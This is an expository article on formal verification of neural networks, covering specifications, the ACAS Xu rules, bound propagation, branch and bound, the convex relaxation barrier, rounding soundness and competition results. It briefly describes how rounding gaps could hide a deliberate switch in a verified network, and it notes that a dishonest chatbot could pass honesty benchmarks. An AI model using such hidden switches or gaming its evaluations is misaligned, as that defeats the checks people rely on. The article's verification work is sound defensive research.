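# Formal verification of neural networks and the limits of guarantees without simulation

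## What does it mean to prove something about a neural network?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers apply it to computer chips, security protocols and software. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always halts and returns the right number. More recently, researchers have tried to give the same kind of proof for neural networks, the trained systems behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots.

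Most of what anyone knows about the behaviour of a large neural network comes from running it and looking at the results, even though a network seems well suited to proof. It is a mathematical function, its owner can print out every number in it, and running it takes little more than multiplication and addition.

### Layers, weights and the forward pass

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier the input list holds the brightness of each pixel and the output list holds one score per label; the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Between input and output lies a chain of layers. Each layer takes the list $x$ that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a matrix $A$, adds a list of constants $b$, and applies a simple function $\sigma$, the activation function, to the result:

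$$x \mapsto \sigma(Ax + b)$$

The numbers in $A$ and $b$ are the network's weights (textbooks often call the numbers in $b$ biases, but "weights" covers both here). Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on example data are good enough. After training, the weights are fixed and determine the output for every possible input.

A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Since its graph consists of two straight pieces, a network whose only activation function is ReLU is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and on each region the network computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A forward pass is one run of the network on one input, layer by layer.

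Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two networks small enough to read in full. Each takes two numbers, has three ReLU units and returns one number. One of them computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

The last two terms always add up to $x_2$, so the output is $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + x_2$, which is the larger of the two inputs. That is already a proof about infinitely many inputs, and it took one line. The other network has the same shape and messier weights:

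$$0.24\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.33x_1 + 0.2x_2) + 0.84\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.1x_1 + 1.13x_2) + 0.97\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2) + 0.07$$

Bollig says it is less clear what this network computes and gives three forward passes: the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) produce 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. This network, too, returns roughly the larger number on these inputs, but it doesn't do so on every input, and someone who had only these runs would miss that. ReLU never returns a negative number, and the weights on the three ReLU terms are all positive, so the output is never below 0.07. On the input (−5, −5), the network returns 0.07, while the correct maximum is −5.

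So with three units, reading the weights can tell us more than running the network on a handful of inputs. But this method does not obviously scale. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on (passing its value through) or off (returning zero), so three units allow at most eight combinations. Three hundred units allow up to $2^{300}$, and a network of that size is tiny by current standards. The weights of a large network still determine everything it will ever output, but nobody can work out its behaviour just by looking at them, so people run the network on inputs and observe what it does. Philosophers call large-scale behaviour weakly emergent if it follows from small-scale rules but can be derived only by simulation, and the behaviour of trained networks may be an example.

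### Specifications, tests and proofs

A proof needs a statement to prove. Turing had one, because mathematics already defines the factorial. No such definition exists for recognising a cat, and as Albarghouthi points out, the absence of a definition is the reason people train a network for the job in the first place. What people can write down is something narrower: a specification, a precise statement of what the outputs must satisfy and for which inputs. The usual form combines a condition $P$ on the input with a condition $Q$ on the output of the network $f$:

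$$\text{for every } x:\quad \text{if } P(x) \text{ then } Q(f(x)).$$

The oldest standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks take measurements such as an intruding aircraft's distance, angle and speed, and score five advisories ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025), the system's designers formulated nine properties for it. One reflects the idea that a slow aircraft more than ten miles away is no cause for alarm. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and flying at most 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself is flying at least 1,145 feet per second. *Reluplex* (2017)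 introduced a solver that could check such properties on the ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than any that earlier techniques could analyse.

An input that satisfies the condition $P$ but violates the condition $Q$ is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the specification. A passing test shows only that the specification holds for the input tested, whereas a proof covers every input that satisfies $P$. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) bases its case for verification in safety-critical systems on this difference.

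*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that testing can miss errors very close to the inputs tested. The researchers took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that would flip the label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that a person can barely see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise nearly twice as large (0.1) caused no errors. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by randomly sampling around an image. A tester could therefore try thousands of random variations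 on an image, find no errors, and still miss an adversarial example close to it.

This discovery drew most of the researchers into the field and is usually given as the reason it exists. Cordeiro and colleagues note, however, that verification started with networks that control autonomous systems and only later spread to robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input not change the answer. Work on adversarial examples continues, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

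Robustness around a single image is a local property, meaning that it concerns all inputs in a small region around one given input. A global property concerns a network's whole input domain, or its behaviour over a whole input distribution. Both can have the same logical form ("for every input such that..."), but a global property covers more of the input space. Local properties dominate the literature partly because global ones are hard to specify. Ideally, a specification for an image classifier would cover all realistic images, but as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, in most cases there is no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. The common workaround is to draw a small region around each training image and make one local claim per region.

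A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove that a network meets a specification, for instance by bounding the values that each layer can produce. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every property of the kind it handles. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", but Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) note in *When to Trust AI* that such verifiers scale better than complete ones. Soundness matters more than completeness for safety, because an unsound verifier can certify a network that violates its specification, while an incomplete one leaves some true properties unproved.

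Soundness normally refers to an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round at every step. Cordeiro and colleagues list this mismatch among the field's unsolved problems. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents constructions that exploit it even when the verifier and the deployed network use the same numerical precision.

### Four kinds of property

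The ACAS Xu rule is an *input-output rule*, which constrains each output on its own for every input in some domain. Such a rule is local when the domain is a small ball around one image. The ACAS Xu rules count as global because they cover every situation of a certain type that an aircraft could be in.

A *relational property* compares several runs. In Albarghouthi's example, a network estimates house prices, and its estimate should not go down if the floor area goes up and nothing else changes. This requirement is called monotonicity, and no single forward pass can violate it, because an estimate is too low only in comparison with another estimate. Fairness is often relational too (two loan applicants who differ only in gender should get the same answer), and so is the equivalence of two networks. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. *Branch and Bound for Relational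 Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) includes global robustness among them, as a relation between runs on neighbouring inputs anywhere in the domain. A sensible definition of global robustness has to make some allowance for inputs near a decision boundary, because any classifier that uses more than one label has such a boundary, and two nearly identical inputs on either side of it will get different labels.

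Relational properties are typically global, but they can be local. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, checks monotonicity one sample at a time, with each query fixing a background and a target and varying only the target's intensity. A standard way to turn a relation into an input-output rule is to put two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network with two inputs. Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that an existing checker for input-output rules can decide monotonicity without modification.

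An *average* is a quantity computed over a distribution of inputs, such as a classifier's accuracy or the probability that a controller's output is unsafe. Unlike a rule, which forbids exceptions, an average measures how often they occur. Most averages of interest are global, but some are local, such as how often small random disturbances of a single input cause an error. Both kinds are meaningless without a specified distribution, and a proof about one distribution is of little use if the network's inputs then come from another.

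Some of the properties people most want to check are *behavioural properties with no agreed formal statement*. Honesty in a chatbot is an example. It is a global property, because people want a chatbot to be honest on every question, not only on those near a particular one. Specifying it would require a mathematical condition that separates honest answers from dishonest ones for any text, and there is no accepted candidate. Scoring a chatbot on a list of questions with known answers measures its average accuracy on that list, but a dishonest system could also score well. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others, observes that formal verification often cannot handle semantic properties because they typically have no analytical form. The participants also could not find one concise definition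 of "safety". Albarghouthi and others in the field argue that specification is harder than verification.

Cordeiro and colleagues instead distinguish geometric properties (such as local robustness), hyperproperties and domain-specific properties (such as the ACAS Xu rules). This scheme suits what current verifiers handle, so it has no category for averages or honesty.

### Three strengths of result

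Results also differ in how much they rule out. A *worst-case proof* shows that a statement is true without exception, given the network's weights and the specification's assumptions. A *bound with stated confidence* comes from running the network on randomly drawn inputs and inferring its overall behaviour from the results. It has a small, known chance of being false because the sample was unrepresentative. An *estimate* is a number with no bound on its error.

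*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a bound that holds with a stated confidence and goes back to the statistician Wilks. Suppose we draw 299 random inputs from a region and record the largest output. The chance that every draw misses the 1 percent of the region with the largest outputs is $0.99^{299}$, just under 5 percent. So with 95 percent confidence, at most 1 percent of the region produces a larger output than the one recorded. The bound does not limit how much larger those outputs might be, and 1 percent of a region can easily contain adversarial examples.

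The strength of a result is separate from the kind of property it concerns, so a worst-case proof can be about a probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give such a proof in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, for networks whose inputs carry Gaussian noise. Their method cuts the input space into boxes and tries to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The probability that an input falls in a given box is easy to calculate. If the boxes proved safe hold 97 percent of the probability and the boxes proved unsafe hold 1 percent, the true probability of a safe output lies between 97 and 99 percent. These bounds have no sampling error, because the method uses samples only to decide where to cut.

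It is not always obvious how strong a guarantee a published figure gives. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators certify AI systems with RoMA, a statistical tool they describe as giving a definitive upper bound on a system's failure rate. RoMA runs a network on many random variations of one input, records the highest score that any wrong label receives each time, fits a normal curve to those scores, and calculates the probability of failure from the curve. On ACAS Xu networks of 300 neurons, where exact counting is feasible, the results came within 1 percent of the true values, which is good evidence for networks of that type. But when failures are rare, the answer depends on the far tail of the curve, where there are few or no samples, and testing the fit on the bulk of the data does little to confirm that the tail is accurate. Where the normality assumption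 fails, RoMA's figure is an estimate rather than a bound. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption fails in some settings and mention language models under random typing errors.

Benchmark scores for language models are also mostly estimates, at least as evidence about use outside the benchmark. Levy and Perl cite a finding that leading models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5 to 20 percent when only the prompt's formatting changes. One can also calculate an estimate from the weights without running the network, and it remains an estimate as long as no one can bound its error.

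## How does a verifier derive a guarantee from the weights?

A forward pass sends a single point through a network. A verifier sends a whole region through it and keeps track of every value that could come out. Verification methods differ mainly in how they describe that region: a coarse description is cheap to compute but proves less. A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how the main methods work:

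$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose that both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and that the specification requires $y$ never to exceed 2.5.

### A proof in two failed attempts and one success

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which stores only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie in $[-2, 2]$. ReLU turns that interval into $[0, 2]$, and the sum of two numbers from $[0, 2]$ lies in $[0, 4]$. So $y \le 4$, which is true but doesn't settle whether the specification holds. The bound is loose because the intervals don't record that both units depend on the same $x_2$. The two units can't both reach 2 at once, since $x_1 + x_2$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 - x_2$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = -1$.

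A linear relaxation preserves that dependence. On $[-2, 2]$ the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from $(-2, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le z/2 + 1$. Applying this to both units gives

$$y \;\le\; \left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1\right) + \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\right) \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

This time $x_2$ cancels and the bound drops to 3. That is still above 2.5, so a verifier that stopped here would return "unknown" even though the property is true.

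The remaining slack comes from the bend in ReLU, and splitting into cases removes it. Start with the sign of $x_1 + x_2$:

- If $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, the first unit is off, so $y = h_2 \le 2$. This case needs no further work.
- If $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, the first unit is on and $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$. The line for the second unit gives $y \le 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1$, which can still reach 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$.
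  - If $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, both units are on and $y = 2x_1 \le 2$.
  - If $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, only the first unit is on and $y = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$.

The three final cases cover every input, and $y \le 2$ in all of them, so the specification holds. The bound is exact because the formula $2x_1$ equals 2 wherever $x_1 = 1$. Two ReLUs allow four on/off combinations, but three cases were enough because the first could be proved without splitting on the second unit.

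Each step of this proof worked with weights and ranges, without running the network on any input, and the conclusion covers infinitely many inputs. Practical verifiers also run the network, mostly to look for counterexamples before they attempt a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest round of the field's annual contest. One entrant, NNV, tries a fixed number of simulated inputs and starts a proof only if none violates the specification.

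### Carrying bounds through many layers

For a unit with incoming weights $w_j$ and constant $b$, whose incoming values lie between $l_j$ and $u_j$, interval arithmetic computes the lower end of the sum as

$$b + \sum_j \big(\max(w_j, 0)\, l_j + \min(w_j, 0)\, u_j\big)$$

and obtains the upper end by swapping $l_j$ and $u_j$. This costs about as much as two forward passes. The trouble is depth. Each layer loses some dependence between units, and the next layer starts from the inflated intervals. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, an online guide, considers plain intervals usable for networks of two to five layers and useless beyond about twenty. There is an exception for networks whose training included the interval bounds, since training can push a network towards weights for which the bounds are tight.

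A zonotope represents every quantity as a weighted sum of the same few unknowns, which preserves the dependence between quantities. At each ReLU, the verifier encloses the function's graph between two parallel lines and adds one new unknown for the position between them. On $[-2, 2]$ the lines are $z/2$ and $z/2 + 1$, so $h = z/2 + 1/2 + e/2$ for some $e$ between −1 and 1. Adding the two units of the example gives $y = x_1 + 1 + (e_1 + e_2)/2$, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound matches the linear one, but the lower bound of −1 is looser than the 0 from interval arithmetic, so a more elaborate description of the region can still give a looser bound in some directions.

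That lower bound is poor because the two lines had to be parallel. CROWN, a widely used method of bound propagation, drops this requirement. It keeps the same line above the graph, but the lower line can be any $\alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, since all of these lie on or below the graph. In the example, using the same slope for both units gives $y \ge 2\alpha x_1$, which is $-2\alpha$ at worst. A slope of 1/2 reproduces the zonotope's −1, and a slope of 0 gives the correct minimum, 0. The best slopes depend on the network and the property. CROWN picks them by a rule, while its successor α-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step optimisation used to train networks. Every slope in the permitted range gives a true bound, so stopping the optimiser early makes the result looser but never unsound.

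In a deep network these methods usually work backwards from the output. The verifier writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units. To get an upper bound, it replaces each unit by its upper line where the unit's coefficient is positive and by its lower line where the coefficient is negative. It then collects terms and repeats the substitution layer by layer until only inputs remain. To draw a unit's lines, the verifier needs the range of values that enter the unit. It finds these ranges by applying the same procedure to each earlier layer in turn, so a loose range near the input makes all the later lines looser.

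### Exact methods, and why the cases multiply

A verifier needs relaxation only for undecided ReLUs, those whose incoming value could be positive or negative. If the example's input region shrinks to $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1 and $x_2$ between −0.25 and 0.25, both sums are at least 0.25, so both units are always on and the network computes $2x_1$. Small regions tend to decide most ReLUs, which is one reason local properties are easier to prove than global ones. With $k$ undecided ReLUs there are up to $2^k$ on/off combinations, and in the worst case the number a complete verifier must handle grows exponentially with $k$.

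Reluplex, the solver that first handled the ACAS Xu networks, is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which means it combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. It searches for a counterexample, which is an assignment of values to all the units that satisfies the network's equations but violates the specification. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities. It lets a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU relation, repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only if repairs keep failing. This postpones many splits, but the method is still slow. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, note that Reluplex can take several hours to find the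 smallest adversarial change to one input of a 300-neuron network.

A second exact approach hands the problem to a general-purpose optimiser for mixed-integer programs, which are systems of linear inequalities where some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU gets a switch $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1. For an incoming value $z$ in $[-2, 2]$ the encoding is

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le 2\delta, \qquad h \le z + 2(1 - \delta).$$

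With $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $h = z$, and with $\delta = 0$, the first and third force $h = 0$. If $\delta$ can also be fractional, adding the last two inequalities cancels it and gives $h \le z/2 + 1$, the line from the linear relaxation. So an optimiser that first ignores the whole-number requirement starts from the relaxed problem and then has to restrict each $\delta$ to 0 or 1.

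Branch and bound is the general form of the case split in the worked example. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole region. If the bound is too weak, it splits the problem, bounds each part, discards the parts that satisfy the specification and splits the others further. It can split on a ReLU or cut the input region into smaller boxes. Cutting the input region works well when there are few inputs, as with ACAS Xu's five measurements, but not for images, which have thousands. PyRAT, a French verifier, therefore cuts inputs on small problems and splits ReLUs on larger ones.

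α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner in both 2025 and 2026, combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds. The β refers to extra multipliers that bring the conditions of a split, such as $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, directly into the bound calculation. A graphics processor can then bound many cases in parallel, without solving a separate linear program for each. Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, describes the field's remaining challenge as finding the right combination of propagating sets, encoding the problem for a solver and splitting it.

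Reluplex, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on ReLUs are all complete for ReLU networks, assuming exact arithmetic. A network has finitely many ReLUs, and fixing each one as active or inactive leaves a linear problem that a standard algorithm can decide. Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds are incomplete on their own. A complete method eventually reaches an answer, but it can take too long to be practical. When Salman and colleagues gave a mixed-integer solver a one-hour limit, it finished on digit classifiers whose training had made them easy to verify, but ran out of time on ordinary ones.

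### How much neuron-by-neuron relaxation gives up

If the number of cases can explode, it is natural to ask whether a better relaxation could make splitting unnecessary. For one large family of methods the answer is no. Take a ReLU whose incoming value $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. The smallest convex region that contains its graph is a triangle:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

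Salman and colleagues proved that no method in this family can give a tighter bound than the optimum of the problem in which such a triangle replaces every ReLU. This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier. The family includes zonotopes, CROWN and methods that use the dual, a companion problem whose solutions bound the original from the other side. Methods that start from the dual of the exact problem reach the same limit as those that start from a relaxed problem, although they had looked as though they might do better.

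In the two-unit network, the barrier for the upper bound is exactly 3, while the true maximum is 2. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, both units receive the value 1 and should return 1, but the triangle allows outputs as high as 1.5, which add up to 3. No choice of slopes can exclude this point.

To find out whether the barrier matters in practice, the researchers computed the optimal relaxation exactly, which took more than 22 CPU-years. They tested, among others, a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on adversarial examples to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. A fast relaxed verifier failed to certify 71 percent of the test images. The best neuron-by-neuron relaxation failed on 62 percent, and the mixed-integer solver, despite its time limit, failed on only 34 percent. An attack found actual errors on 16 percent. So the network was provably robust on at least 27 percent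 of the images where no verifier of this family could have shown it without splitting.

The barrier was much milder for a network of the same size whose training had directly minimised a relaxed bound. The optimal relaxation failed on 17.2 percent of images and the exact figure was 14.5 percent, so the barrier accounted for less than three points. This network misclassified 4.1 percent of unaltered test images, compared with 3.3 percent for the adversarially trained one. The barrier's severity therefore depends on the network, and developers who want proofs can train networks to be easier to verify, but that is little help to someone who has to verify a network that already exists.

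The triangles discard information about how the neurons' values are related. In the worked example, the absolute values of $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ never add up to more than 2, so $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$. Adding this inequality to the relaxed problem proves the exact bound without splitting. Methods such as k-ReLU and PRIMA derive constraints of this kind for small groups of neurons. According to *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, the computation they require grows exponentially with the size of the group.

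A cutting plane is an inequality, like $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, that holds for every real behaviour of the network but removes part of the relaxed region. α,β-CROWN can also infer cutting planes from cases it has already closed. If it has shown that no counterexample exists with units 3 and 17 both on, any remaining counterexample must have at least one of them off. This gives $\delta_3 + \delta_{17} \le 1$, and the verifier can use this inequality in every case still open.

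*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also gets past the barrier, while still treating neurons one at a time. It tightens the relaxation of each neuron by treating the output as a function of all the separate inputs, not just their sum. Since $x_1$ is at most 1 and $x_2$ is at least −1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ can't exceed $1 + x_2$. By the same reasoning, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ can't exceed $1 - x_2$, and adding the two gives $y \le 2$. In experiments, a fast algorithm that used such inequalities verified more cases than the best possible triangle-based method. But the paper also notes that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem.

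### When the deployed network is not the one in the proof

All of these derivations assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same weights can define slightly different functions on different machines. The differences are usually tiny, but someone could deliberately build a sum like this into a network as a hidden switch. *No Soundness in the Real World* presents constructions that exploit the gap between verified and deployed networks.

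Rounding also causes trouble without an adversary. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that some counterexamples violated a specification on one machine and satisfied it on another. The organisers had not seen this in earlier years. They scored the competition twice, once accepting only exact violations and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth. On one image benchmark, NNV came first under the exact rule, with 190 of 200 properties "verified", but last under the tolerant rule, which counted 19 of those answers as wrong.

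A tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool may correctly prove the original property while another finds a point that violates only the loosened version. For 2026 the organisers therefore required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and recomputed the output in one fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output is within 0.0001 of a violation still earns points but can no longer overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It makes verdicts reproducible, but whether a borderline counterexample is valid still depends on the implementation.

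Some deployments change the network much more than rounding does. Manino discusses networks that run on encrypted data, so that the company operating the network never sees the user's input. The encryption schemes support little beyond addition and multiplication, so engineers replace each ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it over a limited range. An ordinary input can push a value outside that range, and the result may then be impossible to decrypt. Choosing the range from sampled runs doesn't rule this out, so Manino and colleagues use a verifier to compute guaranteed ranges for every unit and fit the polynomials to those. The verifier also bounds the difference between the original network and its polynomial version, but it doesn't yet account for the small random noise that encryption adds. Manino warns that this noise might still push a value out of range, and leaves its verification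 to future work.

### Who checks the verifier?

A verifier is itself a complicated program, and its reports of violations are easier to check than its "verified" verdicts. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample. When a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples from Agate, an early-stage entrant in a 2026 competition, the organisers rejected 955 of its answers. A false "verified" goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

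In the 2026 competition, a tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties in a benchmark of small vision transformers (image classifiers with an architecture similar to that of language models), while α,β-CROWN managed 123. Either ACT has a technique that the others lack, or some of its proofs are false, and the competition can't establish which. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks, which is some reason for suspicion. But the designers of this benchmark had already filtered out images for which an attack succeeds, and no entrant found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks.

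*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses the problem by training networks that have known counterexamples which standard attacks fail to find. If a verifier reports that a property holds despite a known counterexample, the verifier is wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Its networks are fairly small, so passing the benchmark doesn't show that a verifier is free of bugs.

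In the 2025 competition, all 50 SoundnessBench instances had a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 and declared 12 other properties verified, while CORA, a verifier from Munich, found none and declared 18 verified. Under the exact scoring rule, the two tools' 30 false proofs all earned points. With the tolerance of one millionth, the total number of errors rose by 12 for NeuralSAT and by 18 for CORA. The counterexamples probably lay so close to the boundary that rounding on the organisers' machines decided whether they counted. If so, the results don't show whether the tools contained bugs or merely ignored rounding, though the effect on a user who relied on the proofs would be much the same.

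The 2026 edition has 60 instances, some with counterexamples and some without, so a tool must produce proofs as well as find counterexamples to get full marks. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, received one. A penalty can mean either a false proof or an invalid counterexample, so each tool had at most that many detected false proofs.

Errors can also occur before the proof starts. Until 2026, the competition's specification language had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. A new version of the language has a formal grammar and shared parsers, which makes it less likely that a tool will prove the wrong statement.

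### Sound rounding and checkable proofs

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. In the worked example, the final upper bound might come out as 2.0000002 instead of 2. That still proves $y \le 2.5$, but the verifier would return "unknown" for $y \le 2$. PyRAT's developers say that it maintains floating-point soundness, but their 2026 description limits this to CPUs, and modern verification gets most of its speed from GPUs. Safe rounding in the verifier also doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network. For that, the verifier has to add an allowance for the largest error each operation could introduce, in whatever order the hardware performs the sums.

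One way to catch bugs in a verifier is to run the network on some inputs and check that every unit's value falls within the range the verifier computed for it. This takes little compute, and a single value outside its range proves that the verifier is wrong. ACT includes a check of this type, but passing it doesn't prove that the verifier is correct.

A proof certificate is a record of the proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the two-unit network, the certificate would list the two splits and the inequalities to combine in each of the three cases. With both units on, doubling $x_1 \le 1$ gives $2x_1 \le 2$. With only the first on, adding $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$ gives $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$. With the first off, the line for the second unit gives $y \le (x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$. Adding half of $x_1 \le 1$ to half of $-x_2 \le 1$ gives $(x_1 - x_2)/2 \le 1$, so $y \le 2$. The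 checker confirms that the cases cover all inputs and that the sums are right. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or the slopes, and the checker can use exact fractions, so it adds no rounding error of its own.

Certificates would matter more as people write less of the verifiers' code themselves. Vibecheck, which finished second in the 2026 competition without a penalty, was built in two months with an AI coding agent. With a certificate, a user could accept its proofs without trusting the agent, its supervisors or the code. But certificates can be very long, because they have to cover every case and a hard proof may have a vast number of them. The competition does not yet require certificates, though Kaulen and colleagues named them as a longer-term goal in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues did so again in 2026. Even a perfect checker would confirm only the statement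 in the certificate. If that statement assumes exact arithmetic, the rounding error in the deployed network still needs a separate bound.

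## Which global properties have been proved, and for how large a network?

Most published proofs about neural networks cover small regions around single inputs. A few cover a whole operating domain, every pair of neighbouring inputs, or everything a controller will do from a range of starting points.

### Collision-avoidance rules

The ACAS Xu prototype consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs, 300 ReLU units in six layers, and about 13,000 weights. The verification competition uses ten rules. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, so there are 186 combinations to check. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 and 2026 the organisers allowed 116 seconds per combination. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 in 2026. PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45.

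Verifiers have shown that the ACAS Xu rules hold in 139 combinations of network and rule and fail in 47, about a quarter. In each of those 47, at least one input within the range the rule covers makes the network's scores break the rule.

The small number of inputs helps a great deal. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that propagates linear bounds and never splits the problem into smaller cases, proved only 54 of the 139 true rules. Agate used plain interval arithmetic but proved 85, because it also split the input region into smaller boxes.

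### Monotonicity and Lipschitz constants

Some of the largest networks with proofs of monotonicity come from computer systems. A database may use a network to estimate how many records a query will match, and a broader query should never get a lower estimate. The competition benchmark NN4Sys contains such estimators, along with networks that choose the bitrate of a video stream and networks that predict where a record is stored. Its tasks cover both monotonicity and limits on prediction error. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 of them in 2026, on networks with up to 37 million parameters and 308 inputs. But the designers had adapted the networks to suit verifiers. In one case they replaced a tree of small networks with one larger network, because verifiers couldn't handle the step that chooses between branches.

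Networks that were not trained to be monotonic tend not to be. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity tasks on 31 ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. The organisers have not yet published a description of this benchmark, so it is unclear how large the violations are or whether they would matter in flight.

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output can change. The network $f$ has global Lipschitz constant $L$ if

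$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \qquad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } x'.$$

An upper bound on $L$ follows directly from the weights. In the two-unit network that served as the example for verifiers, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, if each input changes by at most $\varepsilon$, each sum changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so each unit changes by at most $2\varepsilon$ and $y$ by at most $4\varepsilon$. The true limit is $2\varepsilon$, because on every linear piece $y$ equals $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ or 0.

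This calculation takes about as much computation as reading the weights once, so it can provide a proven global Lipschitz bound for a feedforward ReLU network of any size. But the overestimate multiplies from layer to layer. If each layer doubles it, the bound is about a thousand times too large after ten layers, and we can learn almost nothing about a deep network from a bound that loose.

A tight Lipschitz constant $L$ would be valuable because it could be used to prove robustness for many inputs at once. If an input changes by at most $\varepsilon$, no score can change by more than $L\varepsilon$. A label whose score leads all others by more than $2L\varepsilon$ therefore keeps its lead, and this holds everywhere in the input space.

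### Global robustness

Global robustness needs an exception for inputs near a decision boundary. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) bases this exception on the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top label. The paper's property requires the network to give two inputs the same label if they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the network is highly confident on both.

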